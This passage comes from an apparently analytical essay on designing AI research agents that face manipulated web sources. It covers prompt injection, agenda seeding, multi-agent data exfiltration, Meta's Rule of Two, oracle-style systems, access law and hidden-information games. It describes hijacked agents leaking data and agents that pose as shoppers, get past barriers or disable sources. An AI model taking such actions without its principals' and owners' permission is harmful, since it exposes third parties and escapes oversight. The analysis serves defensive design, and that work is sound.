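When no source has that authority, a design can still limit one page's effect on the conclusion. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "map-reduce" pattern, in which a separate model reads each document alone and returns an answer in a fixed form. For the brake part, each model would return "passed", "failed" or "no result", and ordinary software would count the answers. The supplier's page couldn't change how the agent reads the laboratory's listing, because a separate model reads each one. It also couldn't introduce a new criterion or send the agent to other planted pages, because the models can return only those three answers.

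The supplier still gets one answer for every page it controls, so the earlier limits on majorities and independent sources apply. Isolation also means that no model sees two pages together, so none can notice that three pages copied the same press release. A forum post about a recall would come back as "no result" because no question asks about recalls. A designer could add that question, and a program that compares wording and ownership across pages, but would have to think of each check in advance.

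### Harm through whoever acts on the report

If a scout reports that a brake part passed when it failed, the vehicle maker may buy it and lose $400,000. The agent can cause this loss without powerful tools, and the purchase is what the supplier wants. In this example, a scouting-only design protects the vehicle maker's files and other people's websites, but not the decision that prompted the research.

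Human approval only partly solves this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. A reviewer who knows only what the report contains also has little basis for rejecting a false finding.

Another agent may read the report, which creates a further risk. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents and protected each with CaMeL, but without rules on data. One agent read a database of job applicants that contained a hidden instruction. A second agent summarised the data and passed the summary to a third, whose job was to send it to a colleague. The third agent treated everything in the message as coming from its user, so it followed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well.

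In the researchers' wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to zero when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data to one another separately. A report for a human reader can similarly separate what a source claims from what the agent could establish. If the report says "The distributor's catalogue lists the part as passed, and we could not establish who owns the distributor" instead of "the part passed", a buyer can see that the evidence is weak and has something to check.

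### Ignoring suspect sources

People who suspect that someone is using a source to manipulate them often stop listening to it. A commander who thinks the enemy controls his spies may ignore their reports. American courts keep some kinds of evidence from juries, partly because it could mislead them. An agent can do the same by reading only approved websites.

In the brake part example, ignoring a source makes sense only when the supplier probably controls it. Ignoring a page that the supplier has a one in five chance of controlling would give up the $30,800 the page is worth. The agent rarely knows this chance, and an opponent can exploit that. The supplier might get the agent to ignore an entire honest forum, including a mechanic's true account of a failure, by posting obvious fakes there.

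Cutting off some sources also makes the remaining ones more attractive targets. If agents trust only certified laboratories, a dishonest supplier has a reason to buy one, or even to set up a body that certifies laboratories.

A list of approved sources can also exclude accurate information. In 1967, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams concluded that communist forces in South Vietnam were about twice as large as the official estimate. By his own account, he proposed a reduced figure of 500,000, and a senior colleague objected that the agency couldn't use it because it wasn't official. The agencies settled on 299,000. Whether or not Adams was right, they had poor reason to prefer a figure over his evidence just because it was official.

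### Systems that only answer questions

The case for AI systems that do not act is older than research agents. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They thought an oracle would generally be safer than an AI free to act, but still dangerous because it could influence people through its answers.

Armstrong later worked on two ways to limit that influence. A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers, much like the quarantined model behind a masked page. This leaves little room for persuasion, but a single wrong bit, "passed" instead of "failed", can still cause a bad purchase. A counterfactual oracle earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer. The system then scores that answer against what actually happened, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. However, an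 honest oracle would still give the wrong answer if a supplier had deceived it.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One component would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly to avoid overconfident answers. Such a system should treat the word "passed" on a web page as something to explain. The part may have passed, or the supplier may have written the page. This would address the excessive trust that current agents showed in the experiments with planted documents. But if both explanations predict the same pages, the system can only report that the answer is uncertain, and someone else must collect better evidence.

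In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against relying on systems that don't act. He expects competitors to prefer systems that act by themselves, because a system that needs a person to carry out every action is slower. He also argues that choosing actions makes a system better at learning and reasoning, because the methods that teach it to act can also teach it which data to examine, how long to think and which outside tools to use.

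An investigator who can choose what to test may need far fewer tests. Suppose a brake material fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and tests are always accurate. The investigator can start at 500 and halve the remaining range with each test, which locates the limit to within one degree in ten tests. Random temperatures would typically require about 2,000 tests for the same precision.

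This argument is strong against a system that must learn from whatever data it receives, but much weaker against a scout, which already chooses its data by picking its own pages and probing its sources. The scout loses part of this advantage if it can read only stored copies or must follow a plan made before it reads the first page. A combined-capability design would add evidence that the agent can get only by changing something, such as by getting around a source that the supplier controls.

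Hostile sources further complicate Gwern's argument. Agenda seeding worked because agents chose their next searches based on what they had just read. Following leads helps an agent learn from honest sources, but it also lets a dishonest source direct the investigation. A designer could therefore fix the question, the criteria and the evidence that would count as a refutation before the search begins, but still let the agent choose which pages to read.

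## Agents that can also contest what they are told

Fixing the question in advance does not help if the supplier controls all five pages about its brake part. A scout then has to report that the question remains open, but a combined-capability agent could ask for a false page to be corrected, enter a part of a website that the supplier keeps closed, or take a forged page offline. These acts differ greatly in what they can reveal and whom they can harm.

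### From ignoring a source to disabling it

The table runs from the mildest act to the most severe.

| Act | What the agent may learn | Whom it harms if the source was honest | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring or blocking the source | Nothing new | The principal, which loses evidence, and anyone who shares the blocklist | The principal's |
| Asking the source for a correction | How the source defends its claim | Readers, if the source replaces a true entry with a false one | The principal's to ask, and the source's to change anything |
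| Reporting the source to a platform | What the platform finds in records that the agent can't see | The owner, who may lose the page and income from it | The principal's to file the report, and the platform's to act on it |
| Publishing a rebuttal | Replies from people who know more | The owner, whose reputation suffers | The principal's, since it answers for what it publishes |
| Misleading the source | How the source treats someone it does not suspect | The owner, who acts on false information | The source's, given in advance |
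| Bypassing the source's barriers | Whatever the barriers hide | The owner, and anyone whose private data is behind them | The owner's, or that of a court or regulator with the legal power |
| Disabling the source | Usually nothing | The owner and everyone who relies on the source | The owner's, or that of a public authority with the legal power |

More severe acts do not always bring more information. Bypassing a barrier might reveal the original test record, while disabling the server could destroy it. Ignoring a page is a milder act that helps agents that trust planted pages too much, and it keeps out injected instructions. It barely counts as contesting because it changes nothing outside the agent, whereas blocking a source across a company's whole network changes what the source can do.

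A correction request is most useful when a source is honest but wrong. If the industry register copied a forged certificate, a request might prompt it to ask the laboratory for the original. But if the register changes its entry only because the agent asked, the agent should not count the new entry as fresh evidence. Rebuttals carry a similar risk, because other sites may copy one and a later search could return the agent's own claim as if it were independent confirmation.

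If a platform knows who pays for each account and where each post came from, it may be able to tell whether ten mechanics on a forum are really one supplier, which no reader could establish from the pages alone.

An agent can defeat cloaking by misleading the source. If it poses as an ordinary shopper, it sees the page that shoppers see. But this deception can waste an honest distributor's time, for example when the distributor prepares a quotation for an order that nobody will place. Asking permission just before the test would spoil it, but a purchase contract can give general permission for unannounced tests.

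Even an agent that is good at detecting hostility will often accuse the wrong party. Suppose the supplier controls one page in five, and the agent flags 90% of controlled pages and 10% of honest ones. Out of 100 pages, it flags 18 controlled pages and 8 honest ones, so about 31% of the flagged pages are honest. If the agent only ignores the flagged pages, it loses some evidence but can go back to them later. If it reports them all as fraudulent, 8 of its accusations are false, and withdrawing them later does not undo the harm.

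### The hijacker gets the same powers

Whoever hijacks an agent gains every power its principal gave it. A supplier that hijacks a scout can falsify one report and perhaps steal some files. If the agent can also request corrections in the vehicle maker's name, the supplier can use it to challenge the register's true "failed" entry and to report the mechanics' forum as fraudulent. The hijacker also benefits from the vehicle maker's reputation, because the register may take a request from a known customer seriously.

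In the monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) observes that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's abilities.

An opponent may be able to exploit the agent without hijacking it. A supplier could plant signs of forgery on a rival's honest page so that the agent reports the page. The agent would still be pursuing the vehicle maker's aims, so a defence against injected instructions would not stop this.

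Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action, and not treating good performance in one class as evidence about another. For example, filing 500 sensible correction requests is not evidence that an agent can judge when to get around a login page.

### The Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a simple rule for limiting what a hijacker can achieve. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

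- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

The rule breaks the chain of events that an attack needs. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, if it has no access to private emails, or if a person checks each draft before it goes out. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its property C covers any change the agent can make, as well as sending data out.

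Meta's example of combining A and C is a web research assistant. The assistant fills in forms and sends requests to any address, so Meta would run it in an isolated browser without the user's logged-in accounts and limit the private information it receives beyond the initial prompt. An agent can also switch combinations during a session. The vehicle maker's agent could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the company's own test files.

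mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blog post about the rule, welcomes its hard boundaries and Meta's open statement that prompt injection is unsolved. The security company Evoke Security (2025) calls it a good starting point but not enough. It objects that removing a property limits what the agent can do, and that human approval moves the burden to users, "which we know fails". Meta itself warns that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

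Meta also says the rule does not protect against less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. For the vehicle maker, misinformation is the main danger.

The rule has a further weakness when applied to contesting. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram, which labels every combination of two properties "Safe", including A and C. Meta says an injection has no meaningful impact on such an agent because it has no access to sensitive data or systems, and gives a test environment as an example. On the open web, a hijacked agent with A and C could still report honest sellers or flood a register with false correction requests. Most of the harm would fall on people other than the principal.

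Whether the rule allows such an agent also depends on what counts as a sensitive system. A register or platform is likely to give an anonymous complaint little weight, so the agent will usually need the vehicle maker's account with it to contest effectively. If that account counts as sensitive, which seems the more sensible reading, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. It can't easily avoid this by giving up property A. Meta's example of an agent without A is an internal coding agent that filters its data by author, but a research agent often can't tell which authors to trust.

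### When contesting pays

A rough calculation can take into account what a power is worth, which the Rule of Two does not. Let a be the chance that a scout finds the right answer, V the value of a right answer, q the chance that an opponent hijacks the agent, and h the harm from a hijacked scout. Adding a contesting power raises accuracy by g and raises the harm from a hijacking from h to H. It also causes an expected harm c to other people, mostly through honest mistakes.

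The scout is then worth aV − qh, and the combined agent is worth (a + g)V − qH − c. The combined agent is worth more when

gV > q(H − h) + c

In an invented example, with sums in thousands of dollars, g = 0.08, V = 100, q = 0.01, H − h = 500 and c = 2. The left side is 8 and the right side is 7, so contesting is narrowly worthwhile. If q is 0.02, the right side rises to 12 and contesting is no longer worthwhile.

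The two sides are equal when q is 1.2%. Few principals could measure such a small chance well enough to know whether their own q is above or below that. An agent with a 1.2% chance of being hijacked in each investigation would still have about a 5% chance of completing 250 independent investigations without a hijacking. A clean record of that length would therefore be fairly good evidence that the risk had been below 1.2%, but it would not rule out a new attack later.

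Designers should do this calculation separately for each power. Suppose the figures above cover a bundle of powers, and that requesting corrections accounts for 0.03 of g, 20 of H − h and 0.5 of c. At q = 0.02, that power alone has a gain of 3 and a cost of 0.9, while the other powers have a gain of 5 and a cost of 11.1. It is therefore worth giving an agent only the power to request corrections, but not the full bundle.

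The formula assumes that q stays the same when the agent gains a power, but a more powerful agent is a more attractive target. If q₀ is the chance of hijacking without the power and q₁ the chance with it, q(H − h) becomes q₁H − q₀h. With h = 20 and H = 520, an increase in the chance of hijacking from 1% to 2% raises the right side from 7 to 12.2. The formula also treats q and g as unrelated, although contesting is most useful where an opponent is active, and hijacking is most likely there too.

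It also leaves out retaliation. A supplier the agent has exposed may sue the vehicle maker or refuse to sell it other parts. A website may ban all the vehicle maker's agents, which would make later investigations less accurate even if this one succeeded.

Deterrence strengthens the case for giving the agent this power. A supplier that expects someone to expose forged pages has less reason to publish them, so the vehicle maker benefits even in investigations where the agent never uses the power. If this saved an average of 5 per investigation, the comparison at q = 0.02 would change from 8 against 12 to 13 against 12. But the power deters only suppliers who know about it, and they can also prepare to hijack it.

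The term c quantifies harm to other people, but the vehicle maker is not entitled to cause that harm just because its own gain is larger. The agent still needs a laboratory's permission to enter its private files, even if the formula gives a favourable result.

### Dividing the roles

The principal can use contesting powers without giving them to the scout. The scout requests an action, and a separate agent or a person decides whether to carry it out, so a hijacked scout can only send a false request.

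The next table uses the same invented figures with q at 0.02. The separate agent rejects 25% of useful requests. It approves 10% of a hijacked scout's harmful requests if it checks the evidence independently, but 80% if the same planted page deceives it too. A careful person rejects 12.5% of useful requests and approves 5% of the harmful ones.

| Who decides | Gain in accuracy | Expected harm from hijacking | Harm to others | Cost of review | Balance |
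|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the powers | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Separate agent, checking independently | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | +3 |
| Separate agent, deceived by the same page | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Person who checks each request | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | +2.5 |
| Person who approves everything | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | −4.5 |

With these figures, splitting the roles helps only if whoever decides can reach a different conclusion from the scout. A second copy of the same model may not do so if it reads the same pages. The split gives no net benefit when the separate agent approves 40% of harmful requests.

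A written summary can carry injected text, so the scout should make its request by choosing the proposed act and target from a fixed list and attaching the stored pages as evidence. If the acting agent opened those pages itself, an injection in them could hijack it, so it would need its own quarantined reader or evidence from another source.

The acting agent also has to know whose request it is carrying out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there. It advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. A complaint from the scout's account shows that the scout sent it, but not that the vehicle maker wanted anyone to complain.

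A person's decision needs to be technically enforced. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, which prevents the action. If the scout holds the password to the vehicle maker's register account, the review is only advisory because the scout can still act after a rejection. The reviewer, or software that enforces the reviewer's decisions, should hold the password instead.

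A person reviewing a request needs to see the evidence of interference, the most likely innocent explanation, what the action could reveal and whether it can be undone. Human review is slow, but a decision about a brake part can usually wait a day. A person can also do things that the formula leaves out, such as calling the laboratory to ask for the record. Meta accepts that human approval is poorly suited to some tasks, such as background processes, and is researching agents that could supervise other agents.

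The best choice can depend on the act. A scout can safely decide to ignore a page, and a separate agent could handle correction requests, because these do limited harm if the source checks them. Reporting, rebutting or misleading a source should go to a person, because a mistake can harm someone who never agreed to take part. Bypassing or disabling a source also requires permission that nobody on the vehicle maker's side can give.

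### The law on access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law on entering other people's computers. It prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows. Breaking it can be a crime, and victims can sue for certain kinds of damage.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that courts have read the CFAA narrowly in recent years. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access if they take information from areas closed to them, such as restricted files or databases, but not if they use permitted information for an improper purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation. An agent is therefore unlikely to break the CFAA by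 reading a laboratory's public page, even if the laboratory objects, but may well break it by getting into a restricted folder.

Other laws still apply. After hiQ succeeded on the CFAA question, a lower court found that the company had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. An agent that misleads a source can create legal trouble for its principal without doing anything that counts as hacking.

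*Amazon v. Perplexity* raised the new question of who is accessing a website when an AI agent visits it. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop for its user. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity not to let its AI products use the store, and sued in November 2025. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

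In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold within days and overturned it on 4 August. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

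The court kept its ruling narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes it as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left other claims against Perplexity open and noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that Amazon tried again to have the assistant barred, but the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September.

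Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The complaint also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case remains undecided.

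The August ruling may not cover a deep research agent, which often fetches pages from its developer's servers rather than through the user's browser. Ropes & Gray notes that a court might decide differently if an agent communicates directly with another company's servers. The ruling could also move liability to the principal. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for Perplexity's users, since the court held that they were the ones accessing Amazon. A vehicle maker might likewise be responsible for visits its agent made without the maker's knowledge.

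Stricter access rules would also restrict legitimate investigation. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in the Perplexity case that the CFAA should not prohibit tools that people choose to let into their own accounts, because journalists and researchers use them to study online platforms. But a tool's legitimate uses do not protect its maker from every claim. In December 2026 a New York judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's suit against Oxylabs, which allegedly collected data for Perplexity. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reports that the judge saw no reason to excuse Oxylabs just because it also offers its service for legitimate purposes.

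Amazon wants agents to identify themselves. It made the same complaint about Muse, Meta's AI assistant, which it blocked from its store in September. Identification lets an honest site decide whether to admit an agent, but it also makes cloaking easier. The vehicle maker could have its agent identify itself and then ask an employee to open the most important pages in an ordinary browser. If the two versions differ, the company has evidence of cloaking, and its agent hasn't pretended to be anyone else.

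## What games show about joining or separating looking and fighting

Real incidents are poor evidence of whether an agent that only looks does better than one that can also fight, because nobody runs the same investigation twice to compare them. Games allow closer comparisons because their rules fix how players get information and what they give up to get it. In each of these four board games, players cannot see all of the opponent's pieces.

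| Game | How a player gets information | How looking relates to fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance Blind Chess | Picks a small block of squares to inspect before each move | Looking is a separate move that the opponent cannot attack |
| Fog-of-war chess | Sees the squares its pieces could move to | The same pieces look and fight |
| Stratego | Attacks an unknown piece, which reveals its rank | Looking usually requires a fight |
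| InfoChess | Moves pieces to see more of the board | No piece can capture another |

These games also differ in other ways, so comparisons between programs that play the same game are better evidence than comparisons between games.

### Sensing as a separate move

In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, a player chooses a three-by-three block of squares before each move and learns exactly what is on it. A player who suspects that the enemy queen has reached h4 can inspect the block centered on g4, giving up only the chance to look elsewhere that turn. The opponent cannot prevent the inspection, falsify the result or find out which block the player chose. The player can therefore position its pieces for fighting and still inspect the part of the board it knows least about.

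*Supervised and Reinforcement Learning from Observations in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2022) describes a program trained similarly to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It does not search through future moves, because search runs into problems when the current position is unknown. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) point out in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that people do not play Reconnaissance Blind Chess competitively. Programs for the game therefore cannot be judged against strong human players.

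### When the pieces that see also fight

In fog-of-war chess, a player sees only the squares its pieces could move to. A rook on an open line sees every square up to and including the first enemy piece, which it could capture. There is no check, and a player wins by capturing the king.

Suppose White opens with a pawn to c4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5. Black's move opens the diagonal from a4 to the black king on e8. If White moves its queen to a4, White sees the king and attacks it at the same time. Black cannot see the queen and gets no warning. If Black then pushes the pawn to d4, White captures the king and wins.

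White should move the queen to a4 only occasionally, because an opponent who expected it would defend the king. Zhang and Sandholm estimate that White gains almost a pawn on average by doing this and bringing out a knight the rest of the time. No single reply by Black deals with the threats to both the king and the d5 pawn. A completely predictable player would lose the benefit of the fog, because the opponent would always know where that player's pieces were.

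Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, about 17,000 on average. It then chooses a move as follows:

1. It samples up to a few hundred of these positions and adds them to what it kept from its previous search.
2. It works out an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone.
3. It extends the most relevant lines of play and recalculates until its time runs out.

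To keep the search manageable, Obscuro ignores a position if it can tell that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. This shortcut can lead to mistakes in theory but works well in practice. Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. Running on an ordinary desktop computer, it also beat the top-ranked human in 16 of 20 games.

Obscuro gets no bonus for gathering information. It evaluates the end of each line of play with Stockfish, a standard chess engine that assumes both players can see the whole board. So information counts in its calculations only if it leads to better moves within the search, which looks about 11 single moves ahead on average.

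Zhang and Sandholm also tried a much simpler evaluation that counted only material and the number of squares each player could see. This version scored 55.0% against the previous best program but only about 18% against the full Obscuro. The test does not separate the two parts, so it is unclear how much counting visible squares helped.

The sacrifices and gambles that Zhang and Sandholm describe mostly exploit what the opponent cannot see. In one endgame, White gives up a rook to draw the black king forward, then attacks it with a bishop from one of two squares chosen at random. Black cannot tell which square, so White wins at once half the time and is otherwise left well behind in material. In another game, Obscuro captured a piece with an unprotected bishop. Black could not safely recapture, because White's queen might have been protecting the bishop unseen.

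These examples show how valuable it can be to keep the opponent uninformed, but they don't show players sacrificing material to gain information. In principle, more than a billion positions could fit what a player has seen, but the number almost never gets that high in real games because both players try to see more.

### Finding out by attacking

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag that the opponent tries to capture. When a piece moves onto a square with an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are. The higher-ranked piece normally wins, and if the ranks are equal, both leave the board.

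Suppose a Stratego player attacks an unknown piece with a Scout, one of the lowest ranks, and it turns out to be the Marshal, the highest. The player loses a weak piece but learns where the opponent's strongest one is. If the player instead attacks with a General, the second-highest rank, and captures a Scout, the opponent loses little and learns where the General is. Players can also learn something without fighting, since only Scouts can cross several squares at once, and a piece that moves cannot be the flag.

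DeepMind's program DeepNash (2022) was a major advance in Stratego, but the best humans remained stronger. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger program, Ataraxos. It won 15 games, lost one and drew four against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, who had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos did not adapt to him. Its main training run used roughly 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost.

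Ataraxos uses one neural network to estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are and another to choose moves and predict results. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its options under each one and averages the predicted results. If an attack in one of these imagined games identifies the Marshal, later moves in that game can use that knowledge. Ataraxos can therefore give up a piece for information when that improves its chance of winning, without a separate rule for valuing information.

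Its record against Niemeijer does not show how often it makes such trades. Murphy (2026) notes in *InfoChess* that some of DeepNash's moves plausibly balance material against gaining or hiding information, but that this balance is similarly hard to quantify.

### A game without capture

Murphy designed InfoChess to remove this difficulty. No piece can capture another, and every piece moves one square in any direction. Rooks and bishops see along the lines they move along in ordinary chess, and pawns block the opponent's view. On each turn, a player moves one ordinary piece and then the king, and assigns a probability to every square where the enemy king might be. The score for the turn is the probability the player gave to the correct square.

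For example, suppose the enemy king is equally likely to be on any of four squares, and the player can move a rook to see two of them or a bishop to see one. The rook has a 50% chance of finding the king, which scores 1. Otherwise, two squares remain, which scores 0.5, so the average is 0.75. The bishop has a 25% chance of finding the king. Otherwise, three squares remain, which scores 1/3, so the average is 0.5. The rook's move removes 1.5 of the two bits of uncertainty on average, and the bishop's move removes about 0.8.

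Murphy compared four agents that follow fixed rules. He also trained an agent by reinforcement learning to maximise its score minus its opponent's.

| Agent | How it moves its other pieces | How it moves its king |
|---|---|---|
| VisMax | To see as many new squares as possible | At random |
| BeliefMax | To learn most about the enemy king, given where it is likely to be | At random |
| HidingVisMax | Like VisMax | To the square the opponent seems least likely to see |
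| HidingBeliefMax | Like BeliefMax | Like HidingVisMax |

An agent scored higher when it predicted where the enemy king was likely to be, and its opponent scored lower when the agent hid its own king. HidingBeliefMax, which does both, was the strongest of the four, and the trained agent beat them all. But BeliefMax did better against the trained agent than HidingBeliefMax did, even though BeliefMax moves its king at random. Murphy suggests that the trained agent learned to exploit how predictable hiding is.

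In InfoChess, players cannot destroy pieces, but they can still contest what the opponent sees by using a pawn to block a line of sight. The trained agent gained from lowering its opponent's score, so it had a reason to block with pawns. It moved pawns much less often than VisMax, which moved them to see more squares, but blocking may still matter because a pawn can block a view without moving.

### When looking exposes the looker

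La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Communication under Threat*, study a game in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader that it cannot see. The pursuer can ask for the evader's position at any time, but this also reveals its own position, and the evader then shoots at it. The chance of a hit is

2^(−r/rₑ)

where r is the distance between them and rₑ is the distance at which the chance is 50%. At twice that distance the chance is 25%, and at four times it is about 6%.

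The researchers ran 500 test games for each way of deciding when to ask. SHADOW, their own method, learns when to ask and estimates the evader's position in between. P-DQN, an existing learning method, asked less often.

| When the pursuer asks | Pursuer catches evader | Evader shoots pursuer | Time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.4% | 0% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | 18.2% | 81.8% | 0% |
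| Every 20 steps | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| When P-DQN chooses | 39.6% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| When SHADOW chooses | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

Asking every five steps was no better than never asking, because the evader shot the pursuer in most games. Waiting 50 steps instead of 40 halved the pursuer's success rate, since the evader often got too far away between questions. SHADOW tends to ask when its estimate of the evader's position has become uncertain, rather than on a fixed schedule.

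La Gatta and colleagues rank the methods by how often the pursuer catches the evader, but a principal may also care about losing the pursuer. If running out of time carries no penalty, P-DQN does better than SHADOW when the penalty for losing the pursuer exceeds about 73% of the reward for a catch. Above about 125%, even never asking does better than SHADOW. An organisation that can easily replace its agent should accept more exposure than one whose agent carries confidential files.

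These results also depend on the opponent. All the figures in the table are for an evader trained with SHADOW's methods. Against an evader that used LIAM, a different learning method, the SHADOW pursuer won 29% of games, compared with 32% for a pursuer that asked on a fixed schedule.

La Gatta and colleagues also estimate how many points a pursuer could lose per question before its average payoff became negative. They divide its average payoff when questions carry no extra penalty by the average number of questions. The result was 31.5 points when neither side predicted the other's position, 52.1 when only the pursuer did, and 13.1 when only the evader did. These figures do not measure what one more question would add, because a pursuer can sometimes catch the evader without asking any.

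### Planning to look

A player can also lose time or position by looking. Krusniak and colleagues simulated drones whose cameras face the direction of flight, so a drone has to turn off course to look to one side. They compared active planning, which accounts for what the drone may see later, with passive planning, which does not.

In a simple chase, active planning reduced the pursuer's average penalty, which was based on its distance from the evader, from 12.58 to 9.97 when the evader planned passively. When the evader planned actively too, the penalty rose to 12.98. In a version with obstacles to hide behind, active planning appeared to make the evader slightly easier to catch. The researchers suspect that this game was too complex for the evader's short memory of past observations. They ran only 20 trials of each combination of planning methods, and most of the differences in the chases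 could be due to chance.

The clearest gain came in a warehouse where two robots chose between tasks. One always headed for the nearest task. The other could measure the first robot's position more accurately by visiting a central station. With active planning, the second robot visited the station before choosing a task, and its average cost fell from −0.02 to −1.76 (lower is better). The first robot did not react to the second, so in this respect the problem was more like a single-player one than the chases were.

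### When free information helps and when it hurts

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average. Let U(a) be the value of action a, and let o be what the decision-maker might observe. Then

Σₒ Pr(o) · maxₐ E[U(a) | o] ≥ maxₐ Σₒ Pr(o) · E[U(a) | o]

The left side is the expected value of looking first and then choosing the best action, and the right side is that of the best action chosen in advance. The left side can't be smaller, because the decision-maker can always ignore what it sees.

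The theorem assumes that looking changes nothing except what the decision-maker knows. It therefore does not cover La Gatta and colleagues' pursuer, which reveals its position by asking. It can also fail when looking has no direct drawback but other people know about it and change their behaviour.

Suppose a supplier can sell brake parts to a vehicle maker in unsorted lots at a fixed price. Half the lots are high-grade and half are low-grade. Compared with buying elsewhere, the vehicle maker gains $6,000 on a high-grade lot and loses $2,000 on a low-grade one. Compared with selling elsewhere, the supplier loses $3,000 on a high-grade lot and gains $5,000 on a low-grade one. The vehicle maker can inspect each lot for free and refuse any it doesn't want. The table gives average results per lot in thousands of dollars, with the vehicle maker's result first.

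| | Supplier offers the lots | Supplier sells elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle maker takes every lot without inspecting | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Vehicle maker inspects and takes only high-grade lots | 3, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

Inspections raise the vehicle maker's gain from $2,000 to $3,000 per lot if the supplier doesn't expect them, in line with Good's theorem. If the supplier expects them, it sells elsewhere because it would lose money by offering the lots, and the vehicle maker gains nothing. A promise not to inspect would help only if the supplier could verify it, because the vehicle maker does better by inspecting once the lots are on offer.

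The same reasoning can favour an agent that visibly lacks the tools to contest what it finds. A laboratory might show its records to an agent that can't publish or challenge them, but refuse one that can. However, the supplier example leaves out that inspection can discourage suppliers from making bad parts.

Free information cannot hurt a player in this way when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, as in fog-of-war chess or Stratego. The player can ignore it and still guarantee the same result as before, however the opponent reacts. The supplier and the vehicle maker, by contrast, can both gain from a deal. Results from purely competitive games may therefore make being openly well informed seem safer than it is.

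*Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games* (Palafox, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) studies how to allocate sensors when the opponent knows the allocation. In the paper's example, a defender guards a tower against an attack from one of three directions and divides its surveillance among them. The attacker knows both this division and whether the alarm has sounded.

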